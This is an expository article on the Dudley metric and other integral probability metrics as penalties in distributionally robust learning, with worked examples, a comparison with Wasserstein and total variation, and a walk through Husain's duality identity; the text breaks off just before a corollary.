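# The Dudley metric and other integral probability metrics as penalties in robust learning

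## Robust training and distances between probability distributions

Robust learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that encounter different data in use than in training. The difference may be unintended, as when a hospital treats an older population than the one that supplied the records, or deliberate, as when someone alters an image so that a classifier misreads it. Stating how large a difference a model can withstand requires a distance between probability distributions. An integral probability metric (IPM) is one such distance. It compares the average of each function in a chosen set under the two distributions and takes the largest gap.

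The Dudley metric is the IPM whose test functions are bounded and cannot change quickly between nearby points. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) remarked that the metric had so far been used only in the theory of how distributions converge. It is still used there, and *Coloured Epidemic Models* (2026), a paper of limit theorems for epidemics, defines it in an appendix. Machine learning researchers have since used IPMs in training. They look for the model whose loss stays low for every distribution within a given distance of the data, and this requirement acts like a penalty on the ordinary loss. Most of the published work on the Dudley metric in particular is theoretical.

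### Ordinary training and how it fails

A model with parameters $\theta$ has a loss on each data point $z$, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Write $h_\theta(z)$ for this loss, or just $h$ when the model is fixed. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[h_\theta(z)].$$

The nominal distribution $P$ is usually the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of $n$ training examples. The objective depends on no other distribution, so we can infer little from a low value about what happens when the data change.

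Suppose a classifier is trained on three groups of people who make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, and it errs on 5%, 10% and 50% of them respectively. Its average error is 10.5%. If it is then deployed where the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%, its average error rises to 24%, even though its error within each group is the same. Training to minimize average error weights each group by its share of the data, so the group with the highest error had a weight of only a tenth. (The shares come from a toy example in *Integral Probability Boundaries* by Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026); the error rates are invented for illustration.)

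Deliberate attacks do far more damage. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy on the test images fell from 99.2% to 6.4% when they shifted every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the loss.

### Two min-max problems

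One remedy is to train against the attack itself. In pointwise adversarial training an adversary may move every input $x$ by at most $\delta$ while the label $y$ stays as it is, and the model minimises the loss that remains after the worst such move:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le\delta} h_\theta(x+u,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that increase the loss and returns to the permitted range after each one. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was only 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on clean images, while ordinary training of a similar network reached 95.2% on clean images. A stronger attack could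 lower the accuracies measured under attack. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proved in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common piecewise-linear units, so a gradient search may miss it. Gradient search alone therefore cannot provide a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on the loss under every allowed perturbation.

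Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives the adversary a different power. Instead of moving each input separately, the adversary replaces the whole distribution $P$ by some $Q$ nearby:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[h_\theta(z)].$$

The set of all $Q$ within distance $\varepsilon$ is the neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$, and the supremum is the worst-case risk. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace this worst-case approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They place it between two older approaches, one that relies entirely on a single distribution and one that considers only the worst single outcome, regardless of its probability.

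DRO can give a guarantee about unseen data. If the neighbourhood contains the distribution that generated the data, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the loss under that distribution. Staib and Jegelka (2019) start from this bound in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, and note that using it requires showing that the neighbourhood contains the true distribution and then computing, or at least bounding, the supremum. A larger radius makes the first step easier, but the model must then be robust to more distributions and may fit the data poorly. The difficulty of both steps depends on the distance $d$.

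### Integral probability metrics

For a test class $\mathcal F$, a set of real-valued functions on the data space, the IPM is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|.$$

In the example above, one test function is 1 on the third group and 0 elsewhere. Its averages are 0.1 and 0.4, a gap of 0.3. The IPM is the largest such gap over all functions in the class. If $\mathcal F$ contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, as in every row below, the absolute value is unnecessary.

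| Metric | Test class $\mathcal F$ | Size of $h$ relative to $\mathcal F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\lVert f\rVert_\infty\le 1$ | $\lVert h\rVert_\infty$ |
| Wasserstein-1 | $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1$ | $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}\le 1$ | $\lVert h\rVert_{\mathcal H}$ |
| Dudley | $\lVert f\rVert_\infty+\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1$ | $\lVert h\rVert_\infty+\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ |

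Here $\lVert f\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of $f$, and the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the steepest rate at which $f$ changes with distance. The norm $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}$ is that of a function space built from a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two points are. The right-hand column gives the smallest factor $\lambda$ for which $h/\lambda$ lies in the test class. Husain (2020) compiled these values in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*.

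By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, Wasserstein-1 also equals the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation has a maximum of 2 when the test functions take values between −1 and 1. Kuhn and colleagues halve it, which gives the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. All total variation figures below use the scale that runs to 2.

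Adding functions to the test class $\mathcal F$ never lowers the supremum, so distances can only grow and the neighbourhood of distributions within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ can only shrink. Husain illustrates this with two extremes. If $\mathcal F$ contains every bounded function, with no common limit on their size, every other distribution is infinitely far from $P$ and the neighbourhood contains only $P$. If $\mathcal F$ contains only constants, all distances are zero and the neighbourhood contains every distribution.

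The Dudley class is contained in both the total variation class and the Wasserstein class, because a function whose maximum absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1 has each of them at most 1. The Dudley distance therefore never exceeds either of the other two distances, and a Dudley neighbourhood contains the total variation and Wasserstein neighbourhoods of the same radius. A model that is robust over the Dudley neighbourhood has a stronger guarantee, but it must handle more distributions. Equal radii don't represent equal amounts of realistic change, though, because a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 is a length in the units of the data and a total variation radius of 0.1 is an amount of probability.

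The test class does not have to come from geometry. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, use the losses of the candidate models as test functions. They argue that the worst-case risk depends on $Q$ only through those losses, so a geometric neighbourhood has to cover differences between distributions that do not change any candidate model's expected loss. They also drop the absolute value, since only a rise in loss is harmful. The drawback is that the neighbourhood is meaningful only for one family of models and one loss, whereas a Dudley or Wasserstein neighbourhood describes a change in the data that one can state before choosing a model.

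### Why reweighting the data is not enough

Much of the DRO literature measures distance with a φ-divergence, also called an f-divergence. This is the average, under $P$, of a convex function of the ratio between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ assign to each point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the best-known example. Points to which $P$ assigns no probability cause a problem because the ratio there is infinite.

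Let $P$ put weight 1/3 on each of three readings, 1, 2 and 3. Changing the weights to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.07. Keeping the original weights but moving the last reading from 3 to 3.001 makes the divergence infinite, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is about 0.0003.

A Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of an empirical distribution therefore contains only reweightings of the observed points, however large its radius. A continuous true distribution is not among them, so, as Staib and Jegelka stress, the containment argument cannot show that the worst-case risk bounds the risk on new data. The argument works for IPMs such as Wasserstein-1 and MMD, because their neighbourhoods contain the true distribution when the radius is large enough.

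This objection applies only to some φ-divergences, though people often state it for all of them. Kuhn and colleagues show that it holds when the convex function grows faster than linearly, as it does for the Kullback–Leibler and Pearson χ² divergences. Total variation and the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence allow new points unless an extra condition forbids them, as it does in much of the literature. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both a φ-divergence and an IPM. However, total variation ignores how far a point moves. Moving the reading from 3 to 3.001 gives a total variation distance of 2/3, and so does moving it to 3,000. A metric that allows new points and also accounts for how far away they are needs test functions that respect distance or similarity, as those of Wasserstein-1, Dudley and, for suitable kernels, MMD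 do.

Reweighting is still the right model for some problems. The change in the three-group example is exactly a reweighting, so a neighbourhood that also let people's features drift would make training more pessimistic for no benefit. φ-divergences also have computational advantages. Staib and Jegelka note that for the χ² divergence one can compute the worst distribution exactly in about $n\log n$ steps, while Wasserstein problems take more computation and need stronger assumptions about the loss.

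### Three meanings of "penalty"

The word "penalty" occurs all over this literature for three different things, and the formulas look alike.

It can mean a charge on the adversary. Sinha and colleagues gave up the fixed radius and let the adversary choose any $Q$ at a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h_\theta]-\gamma\, W_c(Q,P)\big\}.$$

The problem then splits into a separate search for each data point $z_0$. Each search looks for the $z$ that maximises $h_\theta(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$, where $c$ is the cost of moving $z_0$ to $z$. A larger $\gamma$ keeps $z$ closer to $z_0$. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, each search has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds. Reported training times are 5 to 10 times those of ordinary training. The method usually takes $c$ to be a squared distance, so its $W_c$ is related to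 the Wasserstein-1 distance but is not itself an IPM.

It can also mean a term added to the training loss, which limits how large or how steep the model's loss function may be. Staib and Jegelka minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h_\theta]+\varepsilon\,\lVert h_\theta\rVert_{\mathcal H}$$

and show that this is an upper bound on the worst-case risk over an MMD neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$. No adversary remains in the formula. The norm applies to the loss, not to the model's prediction, which is where textbook kernel methods put it. A Dudley penalty, in the sense that matters for robust training, is a term of this kind: $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the largest absolute loss and the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

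Finally, a training objective may include an IPM $d_{\mathcal F}(P_1,P_2)$ measured between two sets of data, such as a model's internal representations of two groups of patients, so that training brings them closer. *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (2025) describes the Wasserstein distance and MMD as measures of this gap. This kind of objective does not involve a worst case over a neighbourhood of distributions, and a small distance between $P_1$ and $P_2$ does not by itself guarantee anything about a third distribution.

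Penalizing the adversary and adding a term to the loss are two ways to handle the same worst-case problem. A short inequality relates the distance to the added term.

### The basic inequality

Suppose $h=\lambda f$ for some $f$ in the test class. The change in the average of $h$ from $P$ to $Q$ is $\lambda$ times the change in the average of $f$, and the change in the average of $f$ is at most $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$ by definition. Taking the smallest possible $\lambda$, the size of $h$ relative to $\mathcal F$ from the table, gives

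$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_P[h]\big|\;\le\;(\text{size of }h)\times d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q).$$

For the three groups, the total variation distance is the sum of the absolute changes in share, $0.3+0+0.3=0.6$. The loss $h$ is the error rate, which is at most 0.5, so the inequality bounds the change in average error by $0.5\times0.6=0.30$. The actual change was 0.135. Subtracting a constant from $h$ tightens the bound, because it shifts both averages equally and leaves their difference unchanged. With the constant 0.275, halfway between the lowest and highest error rates, the largest absolute value of the loss falls to 0.225 and the bound becomes $0.225\times0.6=0.135$. This equals the actual change because the entire share lost by the first group, which has the lowest error rate, went to the group with the highest, and that is the worst shift an adversary with this budget could choose.

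The inequality holds for every $Q$ in a neighbourhood, so the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the size of $h$. This bound turns a distance between distributions into a term added to the loss. Husain proved that the worst-case risk equals the average loss plus a penalty that is at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of $h$.

The inequality is imprecise because it reduces the whole difference between $P$ and $Q$ to one number. Kulynych and Asoodeh take the same three groups but assume only that accuracy within each group lies between 0 and 1. A validation accuracy of 0.5 then guarantees a deployment accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8, and from 0.7 upwards the upper bound is just the trivial bound of 1. By taking the validation average into account, they narrow the first range to between 0.29 and 0.71. The loss of precision is worst for rare events and small groups,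 which are often the cases where someone wanted a guarantee. However, their refinement gains nothing for the full class of Lipschitz functions, because adding a constant to any function in the class gives another member with a different average but the same gap, so the validation average carries no information about the gap.

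## What the Dudley metric measures

The bound from the basic inequality is only as informative as the distance in it. The Dudley distance $d_D(P,Q)$ uses test functions $f$ whose height $\lVert f\rVert_\infty$ and slope $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ sum to at most 1, so a steep test function cannot also be tall.

The metric is named after the American probabilist Richard Dudley. Robert Fortet and Édith Mourier had worked with a closely related distance in the 1950s. *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) cites Alfred Müller's 1997 account for the general notion of an IPM. Papers use the names "Dudley" and "Fortet–Mourier" differently, so readers comparing results have to check the formula. *On a Schur-like property for spaces of measures* (2017) defines the Dudley norm as the sum of height and slope, and the Fortet–Mourier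 norm as the larger of the two. *Wasserstein distance estimates for jump-diffusion processes* (2022) uses the sum to define the Fortet–Mourier distance. Huang and colleagues use "Dudley metric" when the functions' height and slope each stay below the same constant.

### Two point masses

The simplest case shows how the budget works. Let $P$ put all its mass on a point $x$ and $Q$ all its mass on a point $y$, a distance $d$ away. The gap between the averages is then the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. A function with height $M$ cannot change by more than $2M$, from $-M$ to $M$, and a function with slope $L$ cannot change by more than $Ld$ over this distance. If the function uses the whole budget, $M=1-L$ and the gap is at most

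$$\min\{2(1-L),\;Ld\}.$$

The first term falls as $L$ grows and the second rises, so the best split makes them equal. That gives $L=2/(2+d)$ and $M=d/(2+d)$, and the distance is

$$d_D(\delta_x,\delta_y)=\frac{2d}{2+d},$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution with all its mass at $x$. A function that attains this value equals $-M$ at $x$, rises at rate $L$ with distance from $x$, and stays level once it reaches $M$.

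Evers, Hille and Muntean (2012) give this formula in *Mild solutions to a measure-valued mass evolution problem with flux boundary conditions*, a study of equations for mass that moves along a line, such as goods on a conveyor belt. They needed a distance under which moving a particle slightly changes the distribution only slightly. Total variation doesn't meet this requirement because it ignores how far the particle moves.

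For two point masses a distance $d$ apart, the Dudley distance is close to $d$ when $d$ is small, equals 1 at $d=2$, and approaches 2 as $d$ grows. The metric limits the sum of a test function's height (its maximum absolute value) and slope (its Lipschitz constant) to 1. For the best test function, slope makes up about 95% of this sum at $d=0.1$, and height makes up about 98% at $d=100$.

### Small moves and distant outliers

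Two kinds of data corruption show how the Dudley metric differs from the other metrics. Suppose every record holds the same reading. A miscalibrated sensor might shift all the readings by 0.1, or a misplaced decimal point might move one record in a hundred to a value 100 units away. In the second case only 1% of the mass moves, so the Dudley distance between the original and corrupted data is $0.01\times200/102\approx0.02$.

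| Change | Dudley | Wasserstein-1 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass moves by 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1% of the mass moves by 100 | 0.0196 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1% of the mass moves by 10,000 | 0.0200 | 100 | 0.02 |

The Dudley metric is close to Wasserstein-1 for the small shift caused by miscalibration and close to total variation for the distant outliers. Which kind of damage counts as worse also depends on the metric. Under Wasserstein-1, the outliers at 100 are ten times as large a change as the miscalibration. The miscalibration is the larger change under the other two metrics, by a factor of about five under the Dudley metric and a hundred under total variation.

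The last row matters for robust learning because it implies that the worst-case risk over a Dudley neighbourhood can be infinite when the loss grows without limit. Moving a share $\alpha$ of the mass changes a distribution by a Dudley distance of at most $2\alpha$, however far the mass moves. A neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$ therefore contains every distribution obtained by moving a share $\varepsilon/2$ of $P$'s mass anywhere.

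All these figures depend on the unit of length. A shift of 0.1 metres gives a Dudley distance of 0.095, but the same shift written as 10 centimetres gives 1.67. The Wasserstein-1 distance would go from 0.1 to 10, so a Wasserstein radius could be converted by multiplying by 100. No single factor converts a Dudley radius, because changing the unit also changes which displacements count as small and which count as distant outliers. Evers and colleagues note this dependence on the underlying distance. When a model has inputs in several units, the definition of robustness therefore depends on how the features are scaled.

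### The metric as a transport cost

Like Wasserstein-1, the Dudley metric also has a description in terms of moving mass, which follows from its test functions in a few steps.

Fix a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and consider only the test functions with height at most $a$ and slope at most $1-a$. Between two points at distance $d$, such a function changes by at most

$$c_a(d)=\min\{(1-a)\,d,\;2a\}.$$

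Conversely, suppose a function never changes by more than $c_a$ between two points. Its slope is at most $1-a$ and its range at most $2a$. Subtracting the midpoint of the range brings the height down to $a$ and leaves the gap as it was. Since $c_a$ is itself a distance for $a$ strictly between 0 and 1, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem applies to it. The largest gap over these functions equals $W_{c_a}(P,Q)$, the least average cost of rearranging $P$ into $Q$ when a move of length $d$ costs $c_a(d)$. Every function in the Dudley class meets the two limits for some $a$, so

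$$d_D(P,Q)=\sup_{0\le a\le 1} W_{c_a}(P,Q).$$

(At $a=0$ and $a=1$, the cost and both sides are zero.) The cost of a move is $1-a$ per unit of distance, up to a maximum of $2a$. Here $a$ takes the value that maximizes the total cost.

The same $a$ has to apply to all the mass, so the Dudley distance can fail to register a few distant outliers when the rest of the mass also shifts. Suppose 99% of a point mass moves by 0.1 and the remaining 1% moves by 100. The supremum is at $a\approx0.048$, where a move of 0.1 already contributes the maximum of $2a\approx0.095$ per unit of mass, and a move of 100 contributes no more. The total is 0.095, exactly the distance if all the mass had moved by 0.1. A larger $a$ would raise the contribution from the outliers but reduce the contribution from the other 99% by more, so the total would fall. Wasserstein-1 gives 1.099 for the same change.

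If each piece of mass could have its own $a$, moving it a distance $d$ would contribute $2d/(2+d)$ per unit of mass, as between two point masses. The average of $2d/(2+d)$ over any pairing of the mass of $P$ with the mass of $Q$ is therefore an upper bound on the Dudley distance. In the example, the bound is 0.114. The bound is convenient when someone has both the clean and the altered version of each record, since the records are then already paired.

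### Separate limits on height and slope

Some authors limit height and slope to 1 each instead of giving them a shared budget. The resulting IPM is often called the flat metric, as in *Computing the Distance between unbalanced Distributions* (Schmidt and Düll, 2023). With these fixed limits, the argument above shows that for probability distributions the flat metric is a transport distance with the single cost $\min\{d,2\}$, so two point masses at distance $d$ are $\min\{d,2\}$ apart.

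Schmidt and Düll explain the cap of 2 with a formula that they credit to Piccoli and Rossi (2014). Moving a unit of mass adds the distance moved to the total, while deleting it in one place and creating it in another adds 1 for each step. Beyond a distance of 2, deleting and recreating mass adds less than moving it. Because mass can be created or deleted, the formula also works for two distributions with different totals. In one of their experiments, three classes of total mass 1, 1 and 3 had shifted copies of mass 0.75, 0.85 and 2.25. The flat metric, which they approximated with a neural network, matched each copy to its source. Wasserstein-1 matched the third copy to the second class because it does not account for the difference in mass. Robust learning usually compares distributions of total mass 1, so it doesn't need this ability, but deleting and recreating mass still explains why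 distant outliers add a fixed amount per unit of mass.

The flat metric and the Dudley metric never differ by more than a factor of 2:

$$d_D(P,Q)\;\le\;d_{\text{flat}}(P,Q)\;\le\;2\,d_D(P,Q).$$

The first inequality holds because the flat metric's test class contains the Dudley class. The second holds because halving a function whose height and slope are each at most 1 brings their sum to at most 1. For two point masses, the ratio of the flat metric to the Dudley metric is 1.05 at a distance of 0.1, rises to 2 at a distance of 2, where the metrics are 2 and 1, and falls to 1.02 at a distance of 100. In the example with both kinds of damage, the flat metric is $0.99\times0.1+0.01\times2=0.119$, of which the outliers contribute 0.02.

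The choice between the Dudley metric and the flat metric does not affect convergence, but it can change the radius in a guarantee by a factor of 2. The flat metric has the simpler transport form, with one cost function and no supremum over $a$. The advantage of the Dudley metric is that a single sum defines its test class and also measures the size of the loss in the penalty.

### Weak convergence and moments

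A sequence of distributions converges weakly to $P$ when the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under $P$. For probability distributions on the usual data spaces, this happens exactly when the distance to $P$ tends to zero in the Dudley metric, or equivalently in the flat metric. Evers and colleagues and *Comparison of viscosity solutions for a class of non-linear PDEs* (2026) both use this fact. *Comparison of viscosity solutions* also relates the flat metric to a Wasserstein distance with the length of each move capped at 1.

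Convergence in total variation is a stronger condition than convergence in the Dudley metric. The point masses at $1/n$ converge weakly to the point mass at 0, and their Dudley distance from it is $2/(2n+1)$, but their total variation distance from it is always 2. Similarly, as a sample from a continuous distribution grows, the Dudley distance between its empirical distribution and the source tends to zero with probability 1, but the total variation distance stays at 2.

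Wasserstein-1 also demands more than weak convergence, but of a different kind. Let $Q_n$ keep a share $1-1/n$ of its mass at 0 and put the remaining $1/n$ at the point $n$. The Dudley distance from a point mass at 0 is

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{2n}{2+n}=\frac{2}{2+n},$$

which tends to zero. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 1 for every $n$. The mean of $Q_n$ is also 1 for every $n$, whereas the limit has mean 0. Convergence in Wasserstein-1 is weak convergence together with convergence of the first moment, the average distance from a fixed point. When the first moment is infinite, as for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the Wasserstein-1 distance from a point mass is infinite too. The bounded Lipschitz distance is always finite, as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) points out.

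On bounded data the difference is only a matter of size. Suppose no two points are more than $D$ apart. A function with slope 1 then has a range of at most $D$, so after centring its height is at most $D/2$, and dividing it by $1+D/2$ puts it in the Dudley class. Hence

$$W_1(P,Q)\le\Big(1+\frac D2\Big)\,d_D(P,Q),$$

with equality for point masses at distance $D$. Huang and colleagues have a similar bound for the flat metric on a unit cube, with a factor equal to the square root of the dimension. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels between 0 and 1, $D$ is 28 in Euclidean distance and the factor in the Dudley bound is 15. The two metrics agree about which sequences of image distributions converge, yet equal radii can still describe very different neighbourhoods.

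The $p$-th order Fortet–Mourier metric takes higher moments into account by allowing test functions to become steeper far from the origin. The slope between $z$ and $z'$ can be at most $\max\{1,\lVert z\rVert,\lVert z'\rVert\}^{p-1}$. For $p=1$ this is Wasserstein-1. For $p=2$, moving 1% of a point mass from 0 to 100 on the real line gives a distance of about 50, compared with 1 for Wasserstein-1 and 0.0196 for the Dudley metric. *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2024) proves that, on a broad class of spaces, convergence in this metric is equivalent to weak convergence plus convergence of the $p$-th moment.

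### Small perturbations in robust statistics

Robust statistics uses these metrics to define a small perturbation of the training data. Its aim, unlike that of DRO, is to show that ordinary training on records from a distribution $Q$ close to the true distribution $P$ gives a result close to what clean data would have produced. Since the result depends on a random sample, the comparison is between two distributions of results, one for samples from $P$ and one for samples from $Q$.

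In *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2020) study the lowest average training loss that a kernel method attains, including a penalty on the predictor's norm. Their first robustness result is qualitative. For every tolerance there is a perturbation size such that, once the sample is large enough, any permitted $Q$ within that size gives a distribution of results within the tolerance of the unperturbed one, as measured by the Prokhorov metric. Two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in this metric if each gives any set at most $\varepsilon$ more probability than the other gives to the points within $\varepsilon$ of that set. Like the Dudley metric, it captures weak convergence and changes little when a small share of the probability moves far away. Moving all of a point mass by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and moving 1% of it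 by 100 gives a distance of 0.01.

To measure perturbations of the data, however, they add a second term to the Prokhorov metric, the change in the average of a function that bounds the loss from above. They add it because weak closeness is not enough when the loss is unbounded. Under $Q_n$ above, the average squared distance from 0 is $n$, which grows without limit while the Dudley distance shrinks to zero. The faster the loss can grow, the thinner the tails of the data have to be. With a polynomial kernel of degree $k$ and squared loss, their condition requires the inputs to have a finite moment of order $2k$. If the data lie in a closed and bounded region, weak closeness suffices, and their stability theorem also covers perturbations that are small in the Dudley metric.

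Their second result bounds the effect when every candidate's loss is no steeper than the $p$-th order Fortet–Mourier metric permits. For every sample size $N$, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions of the lowest training loss is then at most the Fortet–Mourier distance between $P$ and $Q$. The proof replaces the records one at a time. Changing one record changes each candidate's average loss by at most $1/N$ times the change in the loss on that record, and the minimum over candidates moves by no more than the largest of these changes. The penalty on the norm does not change, so it cancels. Replacing one record from $P$ with one from $Q$ therefore adds at most $1/N$ of the Fortet–Mourier distance, and all $N$ replacements together add at most the full distance.

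The same replacement argument gives a bound in the Dudley metric when the losses are bounded. Suppose every candidate's loss has slope at most $L$ and a range of at most $2M$. As a function of one record, the lowest training loss then has slope at most $L/N$ and, after centring, height at most $M/N$. The $N$ replacements together cost at most

$$(M+L)\,d_D(P,Q).$$

For losses between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, the factor is 1.5. If 1% of the mass moves by 100, the Dudley distance is at most 0.0196, so the expected lowest training loss changes by at most 0.03. The Wasserstein bound on this change is 1, which is useless because a loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than that anyway. For a uniform shift of 0.1, the Wasserstein bound is 0.1, which is tighter than the Dudley bound of 0.14.

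Two quite different predictors can have nearly the same loss, so a stable training loss does not guarantee a stable model. Zhang and colleagues therefore study the fitted predictor itself. For convex losses, they prove a qualitative result like the one above if the weight on the norm penalty stays above some positive number as the sample grows. The penalty makes the best predictor unique and makes it change continuously with the data. Without this lower limit on the weight, they need the unpenalised problem to have a unique solution. For losses with two continuous derivatives, convex or not, they also bound the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions of fitted predictors by a constant times the Wasserstein-1 distance between $P$ and $Q$. In finance, *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (2020) similarly applies Fortet–Mourier metrics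 to estimates of risk.

These theorems assume that the perturbed records are independent draws from one distribution $Q$. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a small part of the data is badly corrupted and the rest is sound, and they cite an older estimate that gross errors make up 1% to 10% of routine data. For that case they use the influence function, which measures how the fitted predictor responds to a change in a single data point. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the qualitative results are also difficult to use in practice, because $P$ is unknown and so nobody can tell how small the perturbation must be for a given tolerance. One remedy they propose is to build a neighbourhood of distributions from the training data and make the model robust over all of it.

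## The worst case over a neighbourhood as a penalty on the loss

The upper bound from the basic inequality can be much higher than the true worst-case risk. The exact penalty in Husain's theorem combines two measures of the loss.

### Husain's identity

The first measure is the size of $h$ relative to the test class,

$$\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)=\inf\{\lambda>0 : h\in\lambda\,\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal F)\},$$

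where $\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal F)$, the closed convex hull, consists of all weighted averages of test functions and their limits. Using the hull instead of $\mathcal F$ does not change the distance, because a weighted average of several gaps never exceeds the largest of them. The Dudley class is already convex, so here $\Theta(h)=\lVert h\rVert_\infty+\mathrm{Lip}(h)$.

The other measure depends on the data:

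$$J_P(h)=\sup_z h(z)-\mathbb{E}_P[h].$$

This is the gap between the highest loss at any point and the average loss. An unrestricted adversary would gain exactly this much by moving all the mass to the point with the highest loss.

The penalty splits the loss into two parts, measures one part with $J_P$ and the other with $\varepsilon\Theta$, and takes the split with the smallest total:

$$\Lambda_\varepsilon(h)=\inf_{h_1+h_2=h}\big\{J_P(h_1)+\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h_2)\big\}.$$

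Mathematicians call this way of combining two functions an infimal convolution. Husain's Theorem 1 then reads

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\Lambda_\varepsilon(h).$$

One half of the theorem has a short proof. For any split and any $Q$ in the neighbourhood, the average of $h_1$ rises by at most $J_P(h_1)$, because no average exceeds the maximum. The average of $h_2$ rises by at most $\varepsilon\Theta(h_2)$, by the basic inequality. Every split therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, including the split that minimises $J_P(h_1) + \varepsilon\Theta(h_2)$.

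The value $\Lambda_\varepsilon(h)$ is at most $J_P(h)$ and at most $\varepsilon\Theta(h)$, because either part can take the whole loss. Dividing the loss between the two parts can give a value smaller than both. Husain proves that $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is the largest subadditive function that is at most the minimum of $J_P$ and $\varepsilon\Theta$, where subadditive means that the function's value at a sum of losses is at most the sum of its values at the individual losses.

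### The duality proof

The harder half of the proof is to show that the expected loss under some distribution in the neighbourhood equals the smallest bound given by any split, or comes arbitrarily close to it. Husain proves this by duality in the preprint's appendix.

The proof starts by replacing the limit on distance with a price $\lambda\ge0$:

$$\sup_Q\,\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h]+\lambda\,(\varepsilon-d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P))\big\}.$$

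If $Q$ lies outside the neighbourhood, the bracket multiplying $\lambda$ is negative, so the expression tends to minus infinity as $\lambda$ grows, and the adversary never chooses such a $Q$. If $Q$ lies inside, the infimum is attained at $\lambda=0$ and equals the average loss under $Q$.

Next, the supremum and the infimum change places. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan permits this if the set of distributions is compact and the expression is concave and upper semicontinuous in $Q$, which means that its value cannot suddenly drop at a limit. (The appendix has "lower semicontinuous" at this point, which is a slip.)

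Now fix $\lambda$ and let $g$ range over $\lambda\,\overline{\mathrm{co}}(\mathcal F)$. The largest value of $\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]$ is $\lambda d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\lambda d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P)=\inf_g\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h-g]+\mathbb{E}_P[g]\big\}.$$

After another exchange, the adversary faces a fixed $g$ and puts all the mass where $h-g$ is highest. The result is

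$$\inf_g\big\{\sup(h-g)+\mathbb{E}_P[g]\big\}=\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\inf_g J_P(h-g).$$

Husain reaches the same expression through a rule about convex conjugates instead of a second exchange.

We still have to choose $\lambda$, which adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the total. For a given $g$, the smallest permitted $\lambda$ is $\Theta(g)$, so the added term is $\varepsilon\Theta(g)$. With $h_2=g$ and $h_1=h-g$, the total is the average loss plus $\Lambda_\varepsilon(h)$.

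### The Dudley penalty

The average of a constant never changes, so $J_P(b)=0$ for every constant $b$. Splitting the loss into $b$ and $h-b$ gives Husain's Corollary 1:

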